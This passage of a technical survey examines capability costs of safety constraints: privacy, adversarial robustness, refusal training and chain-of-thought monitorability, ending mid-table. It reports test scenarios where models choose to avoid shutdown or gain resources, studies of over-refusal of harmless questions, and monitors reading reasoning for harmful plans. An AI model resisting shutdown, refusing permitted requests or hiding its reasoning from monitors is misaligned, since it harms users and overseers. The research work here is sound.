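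Yao also claims that the safe policies of a ReLU network have measure zero, which means that randomly chosen parameters have zero probability of producing one. The proof sketch relies on small changes that make a safe policy unsafe. Such changes exist at the edge of the safe set, but a policy that meets the safety threshold with some margin stays safe after a small enough change. Yao's own experiment also contradicts the claim. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold of 1%.

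A related theorem states that a typical training path never meets a set this thin. But each step of gradient descent reduces the loss, so its path isn't typical. For example, the loss x² + y² + z² is lowest at a single point in three-dimensional space, and gradient descent with small steps gets as close to that point as we like from any start.

Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a powerful system will search for exceptions to its rules. That is a serious reason to want strong guarantees, but the share of functions that are safe describes a random draw, not the worst case. Yao also argues that improving capability generally makes safety worse, which would mean an obtuse angle in Young's geometry. In the proof sketch, Yao plausibly suggests that learning broad patterns blurs the sharp exceptions that safety requires, but does not measure the angle.

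The theorem about rare disasters is closer to the sample bounds described earlier. A learner that relies on random sampling to find examples of a one-in-a-million disaster needs millions of samples. But people can also describe or simulate a disaster, or answer the agent's questions, so the bound doesn't apply to every method of learning.

### Checking every network and checking one

*The Alignment Trap* also proves that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. A single counterexample is enough to show that a policy is not perfectly safe, but no known method can check every policy quickly. Undecidability results show that no procedure, however slow, can determine for every program whether it is safe.

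Neither result rules out proving that a particular system is safe. As *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains, mathematicians can prove particular theorems even though no procedure can decide every mathematical statement. Similarly, developers can look for a program and a safety proof together, and choose a design that is easy to check. Such designs may perform worse than others, which would be a capability cost, but these theorems don't compare the performance of different designs. A safety proof also protects people only if its definition of safety matches theirs.

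### Missing information about harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can fully capture harm. The theorem states that the mutual information between the information in a system's specification and O, the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, is always less than the entropy of O. In Young's medical example, the entropy of O is 0.8 bits and the specification supplies 0.4 bits.

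According to the proof sketch, O is external to the specification and must therefore contain information that the specification lacks. This doesn't follow. The result of a coin toss is external to a notebook, but someone can still write the whole result in it. People may well be unable to write down everything they mean by harm, but the proof sketch assumes this gap instead of proving that it exists.

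Whether a gap in information reduces performance depends on the task. Suppose 0.4 bits of uncertainty remain about whether each treatment is harmful. If the system has to label every treatment, Fano's inequality implies that it mislabels at least about 8% of them, and another standard bound shows that the best labelling rule mislabels at most 20%. If the system only has to decide whether to call a doctor, and calling is the best choice whether or not the treatment is harmful, the same uncertainty doesn't reduce its performance.

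## Experiments that set privacy and robustness bounds against trained networks

Researchers have both valid lower bounds and years of measurements on trained networks for two constraints, privacy and adversarial robustness. Privacy protects the people whose data train a network. Adversarial robustness means that small, deliberate changes to an input don't change the network's answer. Early proofs suggested that large networks would lose a lot of accuracy under either constraint. Later networks avoided much of that loss, but not all.

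### Noisy gradient descent

A neural network learns by gradient descent. For each batch of examples, the developer computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. The standard private version is called DP-SGD. At each step, it does the following:

1. It picks a random batch of examples and computes a separate gradient for each one.
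2. It shortens every gradient longer than a limit C to length C, so that no single example has much influence.
3. It adds up the gradients, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. It divides the result by the batch size and takes a step.

The number σ is the noise multiplier, and raising it lowers ε. The developer acts as the trusted curator, so this is central differential privacy.

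Many researchers expected this method to fail on large networks because the noise affects every parameter. A shortened gradient has length at most C, but the noise in a network with d parameters has length about σC√d. With a billion parameters, √d is about 32,000.

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved a lower bound that grows in the same way. They assume that each example's loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. They also assume that the parameters must stay inside a region of width 1, so the average loss can exceed its minimum by at most 1. For every private method, there is then a data set of n examples on which the excess average loss is at least of order

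min{1, √d/(nε)}.

Noisy gradient descent matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Without privacy, the excess training loss can be zero, so the whole bound reflects capability lost to privacy.

In the hard family, each example is a vector of length 1, and the loss is lowest when the parameters point in the direction of the vectors' sum. Hiding one person's vector takes noise of order 1/ε in each coordinate, or √d/ε in total length. If the sum is only about that long, the noise hides its direction and raises the loss by about √d/ε in total, or √d/(nε) per example. The proof covers other private methods by using known limits on how accurately a curator can publish d averages at once.

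For a billion parameters, 100,000 examples and ε = 1, the formula gives 31,623/100,000, or about 0.32. Ignoring constants, privacy therefore adds about a third of the largest possible loss. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives more than 1, so the private method may do no better than parameters chosen without any data. Reducing this added loss to 0.01 would take about 3.2 million examples.

### Fine-tuning large models privately

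Experiments on pretrained models didn't show this dependence on size. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned language models on private data sets of tens to hundreds of thousands of examples. On a sentiment task at ε = 3, the larger version of RoBERTa reached 93.0% accuracy and the smaller version 91.9%.

Larger models also do better without privacy, so a fairer test is how much privacy worsens each model's performance. The same experiments included two sizes of GPT-2 trained to continue conversations. Privacy at ε = 8 raised the smaller model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token) from 18.5 to 23.6, and the larger model's from 15.4 to 19.3. Loss therefore rose by 0.24 nats for the smaller model and 0.22 for the larger one. The larger model has nearly three times as many parameters, so an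 increase proportional to √d would have been about 70% greater for it than for the smaller model.

The training settings also mattered. Developers usually fine-tune language models with small batches and small steps, which gave much worse results under privacy than large batches and large steps. As with Laplace noise in private estimation, part of the loss that seemed to come from privacy came from using a poor method.

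De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, found the same with images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, better training techniques raised accuracy at ε = 8 from the previous best of 71.7% to 81.4% without extra data. The next table gives their results on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

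| How the network learned ImageNet | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 8 | 32.4% |
| Fine-tuned after pretraining on about four billion other images | 0.5 | 83.8% |
| Same pretrained network | 8 | 86.7% |
| Same pretrained network | No privacy | 88.5% |

Privacy lowered the pretrained network's accuracy by 1.8 points at ε = 8 and 4.7 points at ε = 0.5. The drop was far larger with training from scratch, since comparable networks reach about 76% without privacy.

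### Why the dimension mattered less

The hard family spreads useful information evenly over all d directions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, prove a better guarantee for problems in which a few directions matter much more than the rest. Fix the k most important directions, remove them from every gradient, and call the length of the longest remainder G_k. If G_k shrinks at least as fast as 1/k^c for some c above one half, noisy gradient descent has an excess loss of order

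(1/(nε))^(2c/(1+2c)),

leaving out logarithms. The number of parameters doesn't appear.

The formula comes from balancing two errors. Noise in the k important directions adds an error of about √k/(nε), and the gradients in all the other directions add about 1/k^c. With c = 1, n = 100,000 and ε = 1, the two errors are equal when k is about 2,150, and the excess loss is about 0.0005 instead of 0.32.

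To see whether real gradients behave like this, they fine-tuned about 7 million parameters of a small language model at ε = 8, reaching about 90% accuracy, compared with 92% without privacy. They recorded 2,000 gradients during training and found the directions in which these were largest. When they trained the model again using only the part of each gradient in the top 100 directions, it did as well as before. They found the directions from gradients without noise, so this was a diagnosis and not a private training method. The strength of successive directions fell roughly as k^(−0.6), but this isn't the same quantity as the longest remainder in the theorem. They acknowledge that they haven't fully verified the theorem's condition.

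The lower bound for a bounded region holds even when the gradients lie in only a few directions, because noise in the other directions uses up the distance that the parameters may move. The new guarantee applies without a boundary, so the parameters can drift in unimportant directions without affecting the loss. Fine-tuning also has no fixed boundary. The original theorem is still correct, but fine-tuning seems to be easier than the hard problems used to prove it.

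### What public data pay for

Pretraining also gives the network information from outside the private dataset. The theorem covers a learner that gets all its information from the n private examples. In the ImageNet experiment, the network had already learned from billions of images without any added noise, and the private data only had to adapt it. The extra data avoids the lower bound, but the privacy guarantee no longer covers everyone whose data shaped the model.

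It is less clear how well this works for other kinds of private data. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often treat ImageNet as public and CIFAR-10 as private, although both contain photographs of ordinary objects. It proposes testing on chest X-rays and retinal scans instead, since these are sensitive and look little like most public images. It also recommends reporting how well a model does without training on the private data. Such a model has ε = 0 for that data, and some have scored better than models with private fine-tuning.

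Choosing suitable public data can help more than having additional private examples. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) used some of the private data to decide how to mix public datasets for pretraining. On the Enron collection of company emails, this improved results more than saving the same private data for fine-tuning.

### Training from scratch with privacy

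A developer who wants to protect everyone in the training data has to use differential privacy throughout pretraining. To measure what this requires, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels, then predicted how best to use a given amount of data, privacy and compute.

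The best private models are much smaller than ordinary ones. For training with 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. The rest of the compute goes into larger batches, because averaging over more examples reduces the noise in each step. At ε between 1 and 10, a good private run processes 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual recommendation of 20 without privacy.

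More compute can offset the effect of privacy noise only to a point. A larger batch uses each person's data more often, so each step needs more total noise, and eventually the gain disappears. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss improves little beyond about 10²⁰ operations and 114 million parameters. Improving it much further requires data from more people or a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well would require data from a billion people, ε of about 10, and 10²³ operations. Without privacy, about two billion examples could train a model 20 times as large.

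Google then trained such a model, which Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe in *VaultGemma*. It has a billion parameters and an ε of at most 2. Training took 100,000 steps, each with a batch of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training required about 3 × 10²³ operations.

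The table compares its percentage scores with those of two models trained without privacy. ARC-Easy contains school science questions, HellaSwag requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
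| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma, the private model, is roughly as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Privacy doesn't explain the whole gap to Gemma 3, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe. But the gap is large, even though VaultGemma was trained with an enormous amount of data and compute for its size. The gap was widest on factual questions, perhaps because a private model can hardly learn a fact that appears in only a few sequences.

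The protection did work in one test, in which Sinha and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training texts and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no memorised text, even when they allowed small differences, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had memorised some.

The guarantee applies to individual sequences rather than to people. A document could appear in the training data up to seven times, with each copy counted as a separate sequence. Adding or removing one sequence changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4 (apart from the small allowance γ). For a person whose text appears in seven sequences, the guaranteed limit is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. A guarantee for each person would need more noise or more data.

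The bound of Bassily and colleagues explains very little of this loss. The training set has about 13 trillion tokens, or 13 billion sequences, so √d/(nε) is only about one in a million. We can't translate this figure directly into test scores, because the theorem measures loss in units of the steepest slope times the width of the region, and nobody knows these for a neural network. The method that matches the bound also takes n² steps, each on one example. For VaultGemma, that would be about three billion times as many gradients as Google computed. The rest of the lost performance may therefore come from limited compute, the shape of the network's loss function, or DP-SGD itself.

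### A floor for one private method

*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in DP-SGD. The bound applies to one pass through the data in M steps, with an adversary who sees every noisy update and tries to tell whether a particular record was in the data. If the noise multiplier is below 1/√(2 ln M), the adversary can do this well.

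With 1,000 steps, the threshold is about 0.27. If the developer uses less noise, the adversary can keep both the false alarm rate and the rate of missed records below 28%. With a million steps, it is still 0.19, so using more steps hardly helps. VaultGemma's noise multiplier was 0.61, over about four passes through the data. Ertan and van Dijk report that noise at the threshold already reduces accuracy substantially in their experiments.

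This result limits only DP-SGD, so it doesn't establish a minimum capability loss for private training in general. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumption about what the adversary sees, not to the algorithm. A definition that protected only the finished model might allow less noise. Some evidence suggests that the usual guarantees are pessimistic. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, an audit of models with a guaranteed ε of 1 detected leakage equivalent to an ε of only 0.13. But an audit shows only what one attack can detect, and a better attack might find more.

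### Why robustness can need more data

Suppose an attacker may change each colour value in an image by at most r. In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that learning to resist such attacks can take far more data than ordinary learning. In their model, each image has d values and belongs to one of two classes. The average image of one class is unknown, and the average of the other is its negative. Each image is its class average plus Gaussian noise.

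Suppose each image has a million values, and each value averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, in an unknown pattern, with noise of standard deviation 15.8. One labelled image is then enough for nearly perfect ordinary accuracy. We can classify a new image by whether it correlates positively or negatively with the labelled one. The tiny correlations at a million positions add up, so the error rate is about 0.003%.

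An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 nearly always succeeds against this rule. The single training image is mostly noise, and the rule gives weight to that noise, which the attacker can exploit at every position. The correct signal contributes 1 per position on average, while the attacker can remove about 6.3. Averaging more training images reduces the noise in the rule, and with about 60 labelled images, the error rate under attack falls to about 1%.

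The theorem shows that this need for data isn't specific to the averaging rule. When the noise grows like d^(1/4), as in this example, a constant number of images is enough for ordinary accuracy, but every learning method has an error rate of nearly 50% under attack with fewer than order r²√d/ln d images. The loss disappears with enough data, because a learner that knew the class averages would be almost perfectly accurate with or without an attack.

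### When robustness conflicts with accuracy

Also in 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues published a different model, in which the conflict remains no matter how much data the learner has. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the correct label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each with an average only slightly above or below zero, depending on the label.

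Each of 10,000 weak features averages +0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label, with noise of standard deviation 1. Adding them up gives the right label 99.87% of the time. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can reverse the sign of every average, so the weak features look exactly as they would for the other label. The strong feature hardly changes, so a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

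In this example, no classifier can have both near-perfect ordinary accuracy and high accuracy under attack. After an attack, a typical input's weak features point the opposite way from its strong feature, so it looks exactly like the 5% of unattacked inputs whose strong feature is wrong. To classify that 5% correctly, a classifier has to rely on the weak features, and it then gets the attacked inputs wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the ordinary error rate is e, accuracy under attack is at most 19e. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack. If a designer requires 95% accuracy under attack, ordinary accuracy can't exceed 95%, so the capability cost is at least 4.9 points.

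### Unlabelled images and distant classes

In 2019, Yair Carmon and colleagues replied to the first result by showing that in Schmidt's model, a learner needs no more labelled images for robustness than for ordinary accuracy, provided it has enough unlabelled ones. In the example above, the rule learned from one labelled image can label another 60 almost without error, and the learner can then average all of them. When they tried this on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images from the web, accuracy under attack was more than five points above the previous best.

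Extra unlabelled images can reduce the number of labelled images needed below Schmidt's bound, but the total number of images must still exceed it, because an unlabelled image can't carry more information about the class averages than the same image with its label. This requirement matters much less in practice when unlabelled images are cheap.

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues questioned the second kind of conflict in 2020. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacker can make inputs from one class look exactly like inputs from the other. Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in real image sets. On CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack changes each value by at most 8/255 (about 0.031), so it can't make two such images identical. A classifier that assigns each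 attacked image to the class of the nearest original would get all of them right.

Benign structure in the data therefore removes the permanent conflict between accuracy and robustness for these images. But the classifier in this argument already has the original images and their labels. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and matching a new photograph to the nearest of them is a poor way to recognise it. The argument shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but a learner may need far more data to find it.

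### What robust networks still lose

The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, in which the developer alters training images to fool the network and trains it to classify them correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust image classifiers, published up to 2024, with ordinarily trained networks. The last column below includes only robust networks for which Bunzel found the accuracy of exactly the same architecture without robust training.

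| Images and size of attack | Robust networks | Average accuracy without attack | Average accuracy under attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by up to 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length of change up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, each value by up to 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
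| ImageNet, each value by up to 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

These losses are safety taxes, but the averages include many old methods. The ten networks most robust to the larger attack on CIFAR-10 average 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images, about 2 points below the 96.0% typical of the matched architectures. The gap is about 6 points on CIFAR-100 and 5 on ImageNet. The top ten average 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier of any design on CIFAR-10, 21.2 below on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 below on ImageNet, but much of that gap comes from differences in architecture and pretraining.

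Even with matched architectures, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because some robust networks had extra training data and, for ImageNet, Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones trained by older recipes. Both choices can hide part of the accuracy lost to robustness. In two cases, a robust network scored 0.4 points higher than its ordinary counterpart.

Measurements of ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) show how much accuracy depends on the training method. Two of the networks have the same architecture and 87.8 million parameters each. The one from 2022 scored 75.3% on unaltered images and 38.8% under attack, while the one from 2024 scored 79.1% and 53.1%. The test used only 1,000 images, so the difference on unaltered images could partly be chance, but the difference under attack is far too large for that. The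 older network's low accuracy under attack was therefore not necessary for its accuracy on unaltered images.

For another pair with the same architecture, the newer network gained 2.4 points under attack and lost 0.9 on unaltered images. That looks more like a trade-off, though differences this small could be due to the choice of images.

A developer can also reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy by requiring robustness only to a weaker attack. The two CIFAR-10 rows of the table use different definitions of an attack, and the loss is about half as large under the weaker one. A network trained under the weaker definition has no guarantee against larger changes to its input or changes of another kind.

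The larger remaining loss is in robustness. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, but only 75.3% under attack. The classes are far enough apart that a classifier could get every image right even under attack. Nobody has shown how much of the remaining 25 points comes from a shortage of data, as in Schmidt's theorem, and how much a better training method could recover from the same images.

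## Measured costs of safety training and readable reasoning in language models

Developers fine-tune language models to refuse harmful requests, but nobody has defined this goal as exactly as privacy or robustness to small changes. Evidence of its cost comes from measured safety taxes. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, compares a model's reasoning scores before and after safety training and counts a tax only if the score falls.

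### Teaching a reasoning model to refuse

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Its reasoning training had raised its average score on three tests from 40.8% to 63.4%, but had also raised the share of harmful answers it gave to 1,000 harmful questions from 16.7% to 60.4%.

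They then fine-tuned two versions of the model, each for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. One was trained on DirectRefusal, a data set they built in which every refusal follows the same short piece of reasoning. The other was trained on part of SafeChain, an earlier data set whose examples contain long reasoning before the answer. The table gives percentages.

| | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
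|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 13.3 | 30.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6 | 48.8 | 87.4 |
| Average of the three | 63.4 | 32.5 | 56.3 |
| Harmful answers | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |

The safety tax was 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training, possibly because the model learned from DirectRefusal's short examples to think briefly about everything.

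SafeChain lowered reasoning scores less than DirectRefusal did, but it also improved safety less, so the two taxes aren't directly comparable. A developer could match SafeChain's level of safety by sending a random half of requests to the DirectRefusal model and the rest to the original. That mixture would average about 48% on the reasoning tests, compared with 56% for SafeChain. At this level of safety, training on SafeChain's examples instead of using the mixture therefore cuts the tax from about 15 points to 7.

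Nearly half of SafeChain's average loss comes from three AIME24 problems, because the test has only 30 problems but counts as much as each of the others. Chance could explain a difference of three problems, but not DirectRefusal's 43-point loss on the 500 problems of MATH500.

Huang and colleagues also tested two other reasoning models built from the same base, with GPQA as the only reasoning benchmark. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only one point, or two questions out of 198, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's examples. But the model's share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model, LIMO, lost eight points with SafeChain and became no safer.

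Huang and colleagues conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when safety training follows reasoning training. Two data sets and one fine-tuning recipe can't show that a trade-off is unavoidable. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of learning to refuse from that of further fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on a thousand harmless examples with the same short reasoning might have lowered the mathematics scores too.

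### Removing the part of each step that does damage

Some of the tax arises because a training step that improves safety also changes parameters that the model uses for other things. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tests a training rule that removes this part of each step:

1. It computes one gradient on about 200 examples of helpful answers and another on about 200 examples that test truthfulness.
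2. It computes the usual safety gradient and subtracts whatever part of it lies in the plane of those two gradients.
3. It moves the parameters along what is left.

The rule recomputes the two general gradients every few steps because they change as the model changes. If the safety gradient has length 5 and its part in the plane spanned by those two gradients has length 3, the remaining part has length 4. A small step along the remaining part therefore reduces the safety loss by 80% as much as a step of the same size along the full safety gradient. The rule protects general ability only approximately, since it treats the effect of each step as proportional to the step's size.

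The next table compares this rule with other methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of about seven billion parameters. Every method trained the model on the same 10,000 safety examples in two stages, first to imitate good answers and then to learn from preferences between pairs of answers. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU is a broad exam. Higher scores are better on all three.

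| Training method | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Plain safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| Training a small set of added parameters | 100.0 | 29.4 | 64.8 |
| Averaging the trained and original parameters | 73.4 | 60.4 | 72.9 |
| Mixing in 10,000 general examples | 73.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 |
| Removing part of the gradient | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 |

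With the same model and safety examples, safety training lowered IFEval scores by 0.4 to 34.9 points, depending on the training method. Plain training lowered the score by 12.4 points. Removing part of the gradient reduced that drop to 0.4 points and slightly improved resistance to harmful requests, but the drop on MMLU grew from 1.4 points to 2.9. Across the paper's six tests of truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness, the average drop shrank from 5.1 points to 1.9.

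The paper reports an average gain of 42.7% with the new rule, compared with 34.0% for plain training. Each average covers the percentage changes on ten tests, four of which measure safety. About 86% of the gap between the two averages comes from a difference of 2.5 percentage points on one test, SimpleQA, which consists of hard factual questions. The model answered 3.3% of them correctly before safety training, 0.5% after plain training and 3.0% with the new rule.

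On Llama 3.1 8B, the rule reduced the drop in IFEval score from 24.0 points to 9.6. It also reduced the model's score on one safety test, WildChat, from 59.4 to 45.8, though the original model had scored only 15.8. The IFEval drop may therefore be smaller partly because the safety training was weaker.

The rule mainly protects the abilities that its designer chooses to measure. In tests with preference training alone, using only the helpfulness gradient raised the SimpleQA score from 1.6% to 1.9%, while the truthfulness gradient alone raised it to 3.2%. The rule also lengthened imitation training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though mixing in general data took over four hours.

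### Changing the pretraining data

Developers can also try to make a model safer before they fine-tune it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. In one version, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems that face a high-stakes decision and choose what people would want.

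Each test scenario offered the models two options, one of which served a harmful aim such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The extra documents reduced the share of harmful choices from 45% to 9% on scenarios the documents covered, and from 40% to 6% on those they didn't. All the models then received the same fine-tuning, which included ordinary safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with the extra documents chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one without them.

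After fine-tuning, the average score on seven tests of general ability was 49% without the documents and 45% with them. The score on ARC-Easy fell from 85% to 74%, and the score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 66% to 55%. The IFEval score didn't change. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining, the average was 47%. After fine-tuning, that model chose the harmful option only 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on the documents throughout.

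This tax is small, but it applies to a different kind of safety, so it doesn't show that the tax Huang and colleagues measured can be reduced. Choosing between two described actions is much easier to test than resisting harmful requests in general, and these models didn't have the reasoning training that *Safety Tax* found easy to damage.

Even the small loss of capability is uncertain. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor, so Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat the runs to see how much scores vary by chance. Earlier researchers had tuned the web text so that models trained on it would do well on four of the seven tests, so almost any added text might have lowered those scores.

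### What a measured tax can prove

If a safe model reaches a certain score, the best possible safe model must score at least as high. This gives an upper bound:

capability cost ≤ (best score without the constraint) − (score of the safe model).

The safety tax is instead measured from the same model's score before safety training, so it is an upper bound on capability cost only if no unconstrained model could have scored higher. Suppose a model scores 60% both before and after safety training, so the tax is zero. If the same effort spent on reasoning would have raised its score to 65%, the capability cost may be as high as 5 points.

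Finding a large tax with many methods doesn't establish a lower bound, because another method may have a smaller tax. A smaller tax can refute a claimed lower bound, but only for the same task and the same degree of safety. Suppose someone claims that any method that brings s1.1-32B's harmful answers below 1% must lower its GPQA score by at least 20 points. DirectRefusal fits this claim, with 0.8% harmful answers and a loss of 23 points. SafeChain's loss of 7 points doesn't refute it, because that model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the questions. A method that reached 0.8% and lost 10 points would refute it. The near-zero tax on IFEval wouldn't, because it concerns a different model and task.

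The choice of test also affects how large a loss of capability appears. SafeChain lowered the MATH500 score by 4.2 points, which increased the model's error rate by half, from 8.4% to 12.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which were highly saturated, meaning that the leading models' scores were too close together to distinguish them well. On such a test, a score that hardly changes is weak evidence that ability hasn't changed. The paper also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

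### Costs in different languages

Tests of mathematics or general knowledge can miss one likely drawback of safety training because their questions rarely trigger a refusal. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) asked four large open models 300 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. The questions were in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

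For each question, a judge model compared the ordinary model's answer with one from a version without its safety behaviour. Yoon and colleagues define the safety cost as the share of questions on which the judge preferred the answer from the version without safety behaviour. This share isn't a percentage loss of ability, since it would be 50% if the two versions were equally good and the judge never declared a tie.

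The capability loss from safety behaviour was larger in most of the other languages than in English, especially for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. Refusals explained much of the loss on the hardest questions. On the other two sets of questions, the two versions refused about equally often in most settings, but the judge often preferred the version without safety behaviour, mainly because its answers were more practical and complete.

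The weakness of this comparison is its baseline. Developers don't release a version of a model that has had all its other training but no safety training, so Yoon and colleagues used copies altered to suppress the internal direction associated with refusal. The alteration may damage other abilities or leave other effects of safety training in place, such as vaguer answers. Either would make the safety cost look too small. But an altered model may also comply more readily than one that never had safety training, which would make the cost look too large.

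They checked the first problem with ordinary multilingual tasks. The gap between the two versions was nearly the same in every language, differing from the English gap by 0.6 to 1.9 points on average, depending on the model. That consistency makes the comparison between languages more credible, but it doesn't show that the altered models behave like models without safety training.

To test that, they trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on the same 60,000 general examples in six languages. One version then received 20,000 more general examples, and the other received 20,000 safety examples in English. The table compares these two models with the released Qwen3-32B and its altered copy. It leaves out Korean because the smaller models produced garbled Korean text.

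| Language | Safety cost, newly trained 8B models | Safety cost, altered 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| Thai | 39.5% | 45.0% |

Both methods found that this model family loses the most capability in English. That agrees with the results from the altered copies of Qwen3 but is the opposite of the general finding, so the check doesn't cover the models that lose more in other languages. It also doesn't isolate the effect of safety data, because the safety examples were only in English while the extra general examples covered all six languages. With less training in the other languages, the safety-trained model should have done worse in them, yet the measured loss there was still smaller than in English.

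### Keeping written reasoning informative

The reasoning that a model writes before answering also helps people oversee the model. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this chain of thought for signs of a harmful plan. The monitorability tax is the performance or compute that a developer gives up to keep the written reasoning informative.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines the best possible monitor of this kind. Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning, O the model's output, and Y a property of the output that the monitor looks for, such as whether it is harmful. The best monitor knows exactly how likely each output is after each piece of reasoning. Since Y depends only on the prompt and the output, the data processing inequality gives

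I(Y; Z | X) ≤ I(O; Z | X),

where each side is the mutual information once the prompt is known. The reasoning therefore can't reveal more about whether the output is harmful than it reveals about the output itself.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) train models to increase the right-hand side. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for each pair is the natural log of a ratio: the output's probability given its own chain of thought, over its average probability across all the chains of thought for that prompt. Suppose a one-token answer has probability 0.8 after its own chain of thought, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after three others. The average is 0.25, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.25), or 1.16. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero.

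The method focuses on the least informative chains of thought. It also uses a χ²-divergence from the starting model to limit how much the relation between reasoning and output can change. This discourages changes that would give the written reasoning a new meaning readers wouldn't understand.

Anwar and colleagues tested their method on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Developers often train models to reason more briefly because long reasoning takes a lot of computing. The researchers first trained the model this way for 200 steps, then used their method to restore some of the lost information. A judge model gave each chain of thought two ratings from 0 to 4, one for whether it contained all the reasoning behind the answer and one for whether a person could follow it. The monitorability score combines the two.

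| Test | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Share of the loss recovered | Share of token savings given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
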